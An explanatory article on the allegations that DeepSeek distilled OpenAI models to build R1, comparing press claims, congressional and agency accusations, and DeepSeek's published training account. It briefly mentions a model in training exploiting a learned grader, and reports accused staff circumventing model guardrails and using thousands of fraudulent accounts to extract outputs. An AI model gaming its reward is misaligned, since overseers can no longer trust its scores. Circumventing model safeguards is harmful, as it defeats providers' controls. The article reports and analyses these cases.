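# The allegations that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to build R1

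## What was alleged in January 2025, and what distillation is

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released a model called R1, and nine days later newspapers were reporting that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, suspected DeepSeek of having trained on the output of OpenAI's models. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. They do this routinely, often with their own models. OpenAI's complaint was about unauthorised distillation, in which a developer uses a model's outputs to build a competing model even though the owner's terms forbid it.

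R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out its step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The best-known model of this kind was OpenAI's o1, which had come out as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 as a free download, licensed for commercial use, and advertised performance on par with o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 79.8 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students, slightly above o1, and fell slightly below o1 on several tests of general knowledge. The low cost alarmed investors. DeepSeek said it had spent $5.6 million and used 2,048 Nvidia chips to train V3, the earlier model whose base R1 shares, according to a Financial Times story that the Azerbaijani news agency Report carried as *OpenAI says it has evidence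 China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). The $5.6 million excludes the further training that turned the base into R1. If so little hardware was enough, the sums that American companies were spending on chips looked hard to justify. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on Monday 27 January, wiping out almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

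### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil sends questions to the teacher through its API, the paid interface that lets software send requests to a company's model and receive its answers. One question might ask how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. The teacher returns "2 hours 25 minutes", perhaps with a line of explanation, and the developer's program stores the question and answer as a pair. The program repeats this many thousands of times, covering algebra, computer code, letters of complaint and whatever else the student is supposed to get better at.

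The next step is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The training program gives the student a stored question and calculates the probability the student assigns to each word of the teacher's answer, based on the question and the words before it. It then adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the teacher's words more probable. Mathematically, it minimises the sum of −log *p* over the words of the answer, where *p* is the probability of each word. With enough varied question-and-answer pairs, the student also improves on train questions the teacher was never asked.

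Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to work by Google researchers in 2015 on image and speech recognition. (Helen Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.) Originally, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to all the possible answers. The teacher might rate a picture as 90 per cent likely to be a dog, 9 per cent likely to be a wolf and almost certainly not a teapot, and the student could learn from the 9 per cent that the animal looks somewhat like a wolf. Customers of a commercial API mostly get finished text instead of these probabilities, so distillation through an API is closer to buying synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model.

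Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, Toner notes, and academics distil commercial models for research without much objection from the owners. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six small models based on the Qwen and Llama families, which it published. Toner adds that distillation can speed up or skip some phases of training, but cannot copy a model wholesale, because the student's developer still has to build the rest of the training process.

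### Four practices under one name

People arguing over R1 have used "distillation" to mean at least four different practices, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The train example describes training on a teacher's answers. This appeals to smaller companies because the student learns more than the facts in those answers. OpenAI had paid people to teach its models to respond helpfully, and a student that imitates the models' responses learns to do so too. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that start-ups and academics very commonly get "this human feedback step for free" this way, and that it would not surprise him if DeepSeek had too.

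A bare answer shows little of the method, however. Training on a teacher's chain of thought also gives the student the working, for example that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours and from there to 17:05 is another 25 minutes. This text is more valuable to anyone building a reasoning model, but OpenAI withheld it and showed users of o1 only a summary. A developer who wanted the working would have had to get round that restriction, make do with what o1 displayed, or have a model reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. Nolan (2025) suggests in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that what o1 displayed might have been enough, since its visible responses were themselves laid out in steps. Anthropic, a rival American developer, described the use of reconstruction in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It reported prompts that asked its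 model Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed response, and attributed them to DeepSeek.

A teacher can also grade and filter. The student produces, say, ten attempts at an answer, and the teacher scores them. The developer may fine-tune the student on only the best attempts, or may use the scores in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored better. The teacher can also filter out poor training text from other sources. The student's training data need not contain any of the teacher's own prose, so a search for borrowed phrases could find nothing even if the teacher had helped a great deal. An essay needs a grader of this kind, but the train question doesn't, since a few lines of code can check the answer. The definition of distillation has since widened to include this practice. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US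 models* (2026) explains distillation as having an older, more powerful model evaluate a newer model's answers, which would exclude the train example.

Web contamination requires no contact with the teacher. Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT the train question and posts the reply on a forum. Months later, another company's crawler collects that page along with a vast number of others, and a new model trains on it. The model has learned from OpenAI's output, though its developer may never have opened an OpenAI account or known that the post existed. This is distillation only in a loose sense, but it can make a model sound like ChatGPT, and such resemblances were already adding to suspicion of DeepSeek before R1. The Financial Times reported that some experts had said V3's responses suggested it had trained on the outputs of GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

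OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), in force from 11 December of that year, barred individual users from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its *Business Terms*, which covered the API, placed a similar ban on business customers. Whether a court would enforce either clause is a separate question.

### The claims of 28 and 29 January

Four sets of claims appeared within about two days, and readers soon confused them with one another. The claims differ considerably in what they assert and who backed them.

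Bloomberg reported the most concrete allegation on Tuesday 28 January, according to Reuters' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). The version updated the next day, *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), cites people who asked for anonymity because the matter was confidential. They said that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed individuals they believed "may be linked" to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI, and the two companies were investigating. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond.

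Bloomberg described these individuals as "exfiltrating" data, which suggests a break-in, although OpenAI's API is designed to send text to paying customers. Its sources said the activity could have violated OpenAI's terms or been a way around its limits on how much data a customer may draw. Bloomberg did not report which OpenAI models the individuals had queried, how much text they obtained, or how the researchers had connected them to DeepSeek. The timing fits the allegation, since the o1 preview came out in September 2024, V3 in December and R1 in January. But Bloomberg reported only suspicious customer activity and did not trace the data from the API into a training run.

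OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek, but declined to give details. This went further than Bloomberg's report, whose sources had described only the taking of data, though it was just as hedged about who was responsible. A second source, whom the paper described as having direct knowledge, said that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed were DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation. Bloomberg had not reported this. If that is right, OpenAI did not make up the complaint after R1 embarrassed it. The source's account does not establish how much text the accounts had obtained before they were blocked, or whether DeepSeek ever used it. Microsoft again declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to the paper's request, which came during the lunar new year holiday.

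David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump had recently made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was much less guarded. On the Tuesday, a Fox News interviewer asked him whether theft of intellectual property might lie behind DeepSeek's progress. "It's possible," he replied, in the exchange quoted in *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, and he added that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. Chadwick, in *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models*, reports his explanation that a student model sends the parent model millions of questions. Sacks gave no details of the evidence and, in the passages that news outlets quoted, did not say who held it, though Nolan took him to mean OpenAI. He called theft possible but presented distillation as close to established. Distillation could have happened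 without amounting to theft in any legal sense.

OpenAI's public wording was the weakest. Replying to Sacks, the company said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes the statement at length. In a second statement, given to outlets including Fortune and Euronews, OpenAI said that companies based in China, and others, were constantly trying to distil the leading American models, but it did not name DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of the evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

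The firmest language came from Sacks, a government adviser who ran none of the systems involved, and the most tentative from the company that ran the API. Not much can be inferred from this, because a company that may end up in litigation has good reason to speak carefully, and Sacks may have had a private briefing, though he did not mention one. The bigger weakness is that the claims were probably not independent. OpenAI and Microsoft were the companies in a position to see what the accounts had done, and Sacks pointed to no other source, so the four reports may well rest on a single body of evidence that no outsider had examined. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told Euronews that an outsider could not be sure whether the claim was true without OpenAI's data or inside knowledge of how DeepSeek had trained its model. He added that distillation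 was one possible explanation of the model's quality, but not the only one.

Most of this caution was lost in the headlines. Report ran the Financial Times story under a headline about OpenAI having evidence that DeepSeek "used its model to train competitor", and the word "suspects" appeared only in the text. Semafor's headline used "accuses" for a statement about reviewing indications. TechRadar's *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models illegally* went furthest, adding that OpenAI had "evidence to prove it", although the article described only a potential breach of intellectual property and of the terms of service. In one version of its summary of the Bloomberg story, *Microsoft probes if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports*, Reuters changed "may be linked" to DeepSeek to "believed to be connected" to it, attributing the belief to the researchers.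 The Associated Press was more careful. It phrased its headline as a question, *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025), and told readers near the top that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence of intellectual property theft.

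## The accusers' case: what Congress, OpenAI and US agencies have said since

On 16 April 2025 the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the next substantial account of the allegations. Most of the report concerns user data, censorship and export-controlled chips, but a little over a page deals with distillation. The committee was much more definite than OpenAI had been in January. It concluded that DeepSeek "highly likely" used distillation to copy the capabilities of leading American models, in breach of their owners' terms of service.

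### "DeepSeek Unmasked", April 2025

The committee reached its conclusion after meeting with American industry leaders, and OpenAI is the only company it names as a source for it. Its report states as fact that DeepSeek staff bought dozens of accounts under aliases, concealed the payments and got past protective measures. But CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* attributes this claim to the industry leaders, who told the committee they had "high confidence" that it had happened. The report includes no account records, payment records or dates, so a reader cannot tell whether these were the accounts that OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly blocked in 2024.

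The report also quotes a written statement from OpenAI, the most detailed allegation so far. OpenAI said its review had found DeepSeek employees circumventing guardrails in its models to extract "reasoning outputs", presumably the chain of thought that OpenAI was withholding from o1's users. OpenAI added that such outputs "can be used" for distillation. It did not say that DeepSeek had used them for this, and an API provider cannot normally see what customers do with the text they receive.

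OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had used its models to "grade model responses and filter and transform training data". This is the stronger claim, because OpenAI can see more of what a customer is doing when the customer uses a model as a grader. If someone sends a model two answers to the same question and asks which is better, the purpose of the request is clear. OpenAI could recognise such requests from its own logs, without access to DeepSeek's computers, though the logs might not show which DeepSeek model the graded answers were meant to improve.

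As further support, OpenAI said that R1's reasoning had structures and phrases in common with OpenAI's own models. It also told the committee that DeepSeek was the first company to deploy a replica of its o-series reasoning models, ahead of every American lab. OpenAI evidently meant this to count against DeepSeek, but it would be equally true if DeepSeek had quickly worked out the method itself. OpenAI also thought DeepSeek had probably used leading open-source models to write synthetic data, which would not have broken OpenAI's rules.

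The public has only the paragraph that the committee chose to quote, which a footnote attributes to a "document on file with the Select Committee". The paragraph contains no dates. The conduct must have taken place before the middle of April 2025, but R1 had been out since 20 January, so some of the conduct may have come too late to affect it.

The committee's members described the finding with different degrees of certainty. The report's section on it is headed "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", and the executive summary calls the distillation "unlawful" but only "highly likely". Each party issued its own press release on the day of publication, and the two texts were nearly identical. The Republican release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The same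 sentence in the Democratic release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says "was likely trained". Only the Democratic wording matches the report. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, went further in his party's release, saying "we now know" DeepSeek had exploited American models. But when he and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, later wrote to the Commerce Secretary, they said the committee had revealed "potential theft", in a passage that the House Select Committee on the CCP quoted on its website.

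### OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been working out ways round its access restrictions while hiding where their requests came from. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to query American models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", according to a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper The News.

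A year earlier OpenAI had been "reviewing indications", but now it said it knew. It also stated the purpose of the queries, whereas its 2025 statement to the committee had not said what the reasoning outputs were for. This strengthens the accusation, but less so for R1 itself, because the passages that Bloomberg and Reuters quoted do not date the code or name the model that learned from the outputs. OpenAI was complaining mostly about what DeepSeek had done since R1, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was using these methods to train R1's successor.

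OpenAI released the letter publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The brief calls the letter "new evidence", but it describes allegations about activity that OpenAI says it saw. It also says that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed, soon after R1's launch, that the model had learned partly from ChatGPT, which is more than either company had said publicly at the time. Moolenaar treated the allegations as proven in his response to the letter, saying that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

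Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, which leaves roughly three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of running the largest such campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Just Security, an online law and policy journal, summarises DeepSeek's exchanges as aimed at reasoning and evaluation, with Claude in effect scoring answers for reinforcement learning. This resembles the grading that OpenAI had described in 2025, and because it comes from a different company's logs, it makes OpenAI's account easier to believe. A developer that used Claude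 as a grader might well have used GPT-4o in the same way. But Anthropic was describing traffic to its own model, which can't show whether OpenAI's models were used to train R1. R1's training was over by January 2025, and DeepSeek may have changed its methods after R1 made it famous and put it under pressure to produce a successor. Its later conduct suggests a pattern, but establishing how R1 was trained requires evidence from the time of its training.

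### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the complaint that spring. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

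On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), numbered AA26-251A. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and is the most direct official accusation about R1. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data and capabilities from a list of American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". They don't qualify this claim with "likely", as they do their claim that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

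The advisory deserves some weight because of who issued it. The NSA collects foreign communications and the FBI can investigate accounts and payments inside the United States, so they could know things about DeepSeek that no AI company does. They could also be passing on what OpenAI, Anthropic and others had told them, and the pages on DeepSeek don't show which. Those pages contain no account numbers, sample requests or dates for individual models. Their only footnote cites DeepSeek's technical report on V3 as the source of the $5.6 million training cost that the agencies call misleading.

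The agencies also claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner had been more careful in her Senate testimony that April. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought that public information did not make clear how much this was helping them and that it was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Scale is weak evidence that distillation is central, because a company can send millions of requests to someone else's model while most of its own model's ability still comes from its engineers' work.

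### The list and the release dates

The agencies list twelve American models in their allegations against DeepSeek. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and neither could have been distilled from a model that did not exist before its release. The table compares the listed models' public release dates with those of R1 and R1-0528, an updated R1 that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025.

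| Model, as the agencies list it | Public release | Out before R1? | Out before R1-0528? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 Mini | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Perhaps | Yes |
| GPT-4 Nano | April 2025, as GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025, after an experimental version in March | No | Yes |
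| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time for the original R1. OpenAI never sold a model called simply "GPT-4 Mini", but if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini, that was available too. The other nine models came too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe, which ends in mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fall within it only if August counts as mid-2025.

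The list could be accurate if "R1 and V3" refers to two families of models, as it may, since DeepSeek kept reusing the names. Besides R1-0528, it released a revised V3 in March 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Eight of the twelve listed models were out before R1-0528, but Claude Sonnet 4 preceded it by only six days, which left very little time to query that model and train on its answers. All twelve were out before V3.2. FDD notes that developers had already made a similar accusation after the updated R1 appeared, saying DeepSeek had drawn on Google's Gemini.

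The list would then be mostly about models other than the one that caused the alarm in January 2025, but the agencies did not write it that way. A few lines above it, they refer to "R1, released in early 2025". They also mention the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training the original V3. Answers bought from Claude or Grok in the summer of 2025 were not part of the cost of a model released in December 2024. The agencies were more exact about Moonshot, matching its Kimi-K2 with GPT-4o data and its Kimi-K3 with data from Claude Fable 5. For DeepSeek, they attach all twelve models to "R1 and V3" as a group. Somebody may have compiled a list of every model DeepSeek had queried over a year or so and put the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models at the top, but that is a guess.

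The charitable reading also doesn't explain why the list omits o1, the model R1 was supposed to have copied. OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek extracted reasoning outputs from its models. In late 2024 the models OpenAI sold for extended reasoning were o1-preview, o1-mini and then o1, and none of them is on the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can set out their steps when asked, but OpenAI had not trained them to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek could have used them to get well-phrased answers or grade drafts much more easily than to learn how o1 reasons.

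The skills the agencies list are also a poor match. R1 had impressed people with mathematics and programming, but the listed skills include legal work, creative writing, question answering and "coach/assistant capabilities", with one item for writing that uses chain-of-thought drafts. The agencies do say in general terms that DeepSeek was after reasoning capabilities, but they mention mathematics in their entry for Moonshot and not in the one for DeepSeek.

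None of this clears DeepSeek. The agencies may have left o1 out because their evidence on it was secret, or because OpenAI had already reported it. Their claim about GPT-4 and GPT-4o fits both the dates and OpenAI's claim about grading. But the published list is much stronger evidence that DeepSeek distilled models during 2025 than that it did so for the original R1. An early news report, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, repeated the list of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok versions without comparing dates, and misnamed V3 as "R3".

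### How much data

The accusers' figures for the amount of data range from a few thousand samples to billions of tokens (words or parts of words), but the figures refer to different things.

The lowest estimate comes from Yusuf Mahmood, who had no doubt that DeepSeek was guilty. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, and testified to the House committee in April 2026. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he says that DeepSeek's researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples" for their original attack. His footnote cites only DeepSeek's R1 paper. The number may well come from there, because the paper describes a starter set of several thousand reasoning examples, but DeepSeek did not write that it had obtained them through OpenAI accounts. Mahmood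 also argues that the distillation was "so substantial" that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. A few thousand samples seem unlikely to have that effect on a model trained on trillions of words, unless somebody had chosen them for that purpose.

He adds that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's finding, and cites two articles: a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's investigation and Nolan's piece for Fortune, whose headline attributes the claim to Sacks. Both date from 29 January 2025, before the committee had reported, and both rest at least partly on the January claims that the committee took up.

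The committee's figure of dozens of accounts gives little indication of how many exchanges took place. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. At that rate, 50 accounts would have produced about 33,000 exchanges. The true number could be far higher, because the operators Anthropic described were spreading their requests over thousands of accounts, and a single business account can send many more.

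The agencies' figure is the largest and the least informative about R1. They count billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, but that total covers six companies and the whole period since late 2024. If each of Mahmood's samples was a long worked answer of 5,000 tokens, 3,000 of them would total 15 million tokens, and a billion is about 67 times as much. Both figures could be right, because most of the agencies' total may come from other companies or later years. The agencies give no separate total for DeepSeek or for the four months between the o1 preview and R1.

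The accusation would still matter if the figure were low, because a few thousand good examples of extended reasoning can help a developer more, at the right stage of training, than a much larger quantity of ordinary chat. But a low figure would cast doubt on the agencies' claim that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's method. Mahmood himself told the committee that it was hard to estimate how much these campaigns were speeding up Chinese AI.

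## DeepSeek's account of how R1 was made

DeepSeek described R1's training in the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, in a peer-reviewed Nature article that September, and in a much longer version of the original paper in January 2026. The Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), has a long supplement on the training data. According to DeepSeek, R1 learned to reason mainly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. If this is true, OpenAI's models were not the main source of the reasoning ability that made R1 famous, though DeepSeek may have used them in other ways.

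### R1-Zero: reasoning without worked examples

DeepSeek's best evidence is R1-Zero, an experimental model released with R1. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base.

The training program gives the model a problem, collects several attempts and checks each final answer by rule, comparing mathematical answers with the known ones and running code against test cases. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, with a separate reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The program then uses a method called group relative policy optimization to score each attempt against the others. The score is (*r* − mean) / std, where *r* is the attempt's reward, and mean and std are the average and standard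 deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the train question and only one gets the correct answer, 2 hours 25 minutes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program makes the model more likely to produce the words in the correct attempt and less likely to produce those in the others, then moves on to the next problem.

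This procedure does not need a teacher model. DeepSeek says it avoided a neural network grader because a model in training can learn to exploit such a grader's weaknesses.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, the American school mathematics contest on which R1 later scored slightly higher than o1. V3-Base started at 15.6 per cent. R1-Zero reached 71.0 per cent according to the January 2025 version of the paper and 77.9 per cent according to the January 2026 version, a difference of about two of the contest's 30 problems. An early version of o1 scored 74.4 per cent. R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began rechecking its own steps. DeepSeek printed one example in which the model breaks off its algebra, writes "Wait, wait" and says it has had an "aha moment".

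*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of R1's reasoning, noted that the sources of the training problems were unknown. The Nature supplement later gave the numbers and types of problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its answers were unpleasant to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make a product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it again in four stages.

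R1's training began with a "cold start", supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long worked examples. Reinforcement learning followed, much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write a far larger set of examples, kept the correct ones, added material on writing and general questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on all of it. According to the supplement, this dataset had 804,745 samples, roughly 600,000 of them on reasoning, with an average length of 5,355 tokens and a total of about 4.3 billion. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning. Rules scored the answers to reasoning problems, while reward models trained on ranked answers scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

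DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests over those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
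| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

After all four stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. On a Chinese mathematics contest it scored lower, at 78.8 per cent against R1-Zero's 88.1. The later stages improved programming much more than mathematics, and they most improved conversation, which R1-Zero had been poor at.

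A few thousand cold-start examples raised V3-Base's score on AIME from about 15.6 per cent to 59.0. DeepSeek emphasises that this is lower than R1-Zero's score, but it is still a large gain from very little text, so it matters a good deal who wrote that text.

### Where outside outputs could have entered

In January 2025 DeepSeek said it had tried several ways of collecting the cold-start examples, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but it did not name the models. A reader could suspect that they included o1 or GPT-4o.

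The supplement mostly fills this gap. DeepSeek says it gathered thousands of problems, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the attempts that were both correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3 then tidied the language and wrote out the solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and "an LLM" (a large language model) imitated their versions to produce more, which people checked again. DeepSeek does not name that model. The next sentences describe V3 doing very similar work, so the natural reading is that it was V3, but the supplement does not confirm this.

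OpenAI's outputs could also have influenced R1 through the 800,000 samples. The reasoning samples came from DeepSeek's own partly trained model, with V3 judging some of the answers. For the other 200,000 or so, DeepSeek reused parts of the data on which it had fine-tuned V3. According to DeepSeek's earlier technical report on V3, an older model, V2.5, generated the non-reasoning answers in that data, and people checked them. If the training data for V2.5 or V3 included GPT-4 answers, R1 would have inherited something from them indirectly.

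OpenAI also claims that DeepSeek employees used its models to grade responses and filter data. DeepSeek says V3 ranked the answers for its helpfulness reward model. It does report using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge in tests on ArenaHard, a public benchmark. Some of the requests OpenAI saw may have come from such tests, but OpenAI should have been able to recognise the benchmark's questions, and testing a finished model does not involve filtering its training data.

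DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it acknowledges that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the last part of a base model's training, when developers commonly use their best data. DeepSeek also says V3-Base's mathematics and code data contained a large amount of reasoning text, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

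### What DeepSeek told Nature's referees

When referees pressed DeepSeek on its training data, its researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news story. They acknowledged that R1's base model, like most others, would have absorbed whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

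DeepSeek's statement to the referees directly denies the most damaging version of the charge, that it trained R1 on o1's reasoning. But as reported, the denial covers only the copying of reasoning examples, and the supplement's statement about intent covers only the training of the base model. Neither statement addresses the claim that DeepSeek staff used OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data, and neither rules out ordinary GPT-4 answers in the fine-tuning data for V3. DeepSeek could therefore have told the referees the truth and still have broken OpenAI's terms.

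Some coverage omitted these limits. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek reveals secrets of low-cost AI model* reported that R1 "was not trained on other models' output". This contradicts DeepSeek's own account, in which R1-Zero and V3 generated or edited much of R1's training data.

Outside researchers found the denial credible, based on what they could see. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI examples. But based on other laboratories' attempts to copy the method, he thought it was probably good enough to work without them.

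The referees could not inspect the training data, which DeepSeek has not published. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives DeepSeek a point in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for describing its sources of synthetic data, but none for its methods of acquiring data. It found that DeepSeek had not fully explained where it got the data it used to turn V3 into R1. Peer review could establish that the recipe was plausible and the scores reasonable, but the referees could not verify DeepSeek's statement that V3 edited the cold-start examples.

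### The distillation DeepSeek did openly

DeepSeek made its six small distilled models by fine-tuning four models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family on the roughly 800,000 samples it had made for R1. It trained them with supervised fine-tuning only, without reinforcement learning. The table lists their scores by size, with two models for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
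|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| *Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning alone* | 47.0 | 91.6 | 40.2 |
| *OpenAI's o1-mini* | 63.6 | 90.0 | 53.8 |

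R1 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A student model one-twentieth that size beat o1-mini on all three tests.

The most informative comparison is between two models DeepSeek trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. It trained one the way it had trained R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps, and that model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME. The other, trained to imitate R1's samples, scored 72.6 per cent. For a model of this size, copying a strong teacher worked far better than trial and error. Hugging Face has since repeated the distillation in its *Open R1* project (2025), where models trained on its own set of samples written by R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled ones.

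DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen and Llama models broke no one's rules. DeepSeek owned R1 and invited other developers to distil from it too. Alibaba and Meta had released Qwen and Llama under licences that let others modify them.

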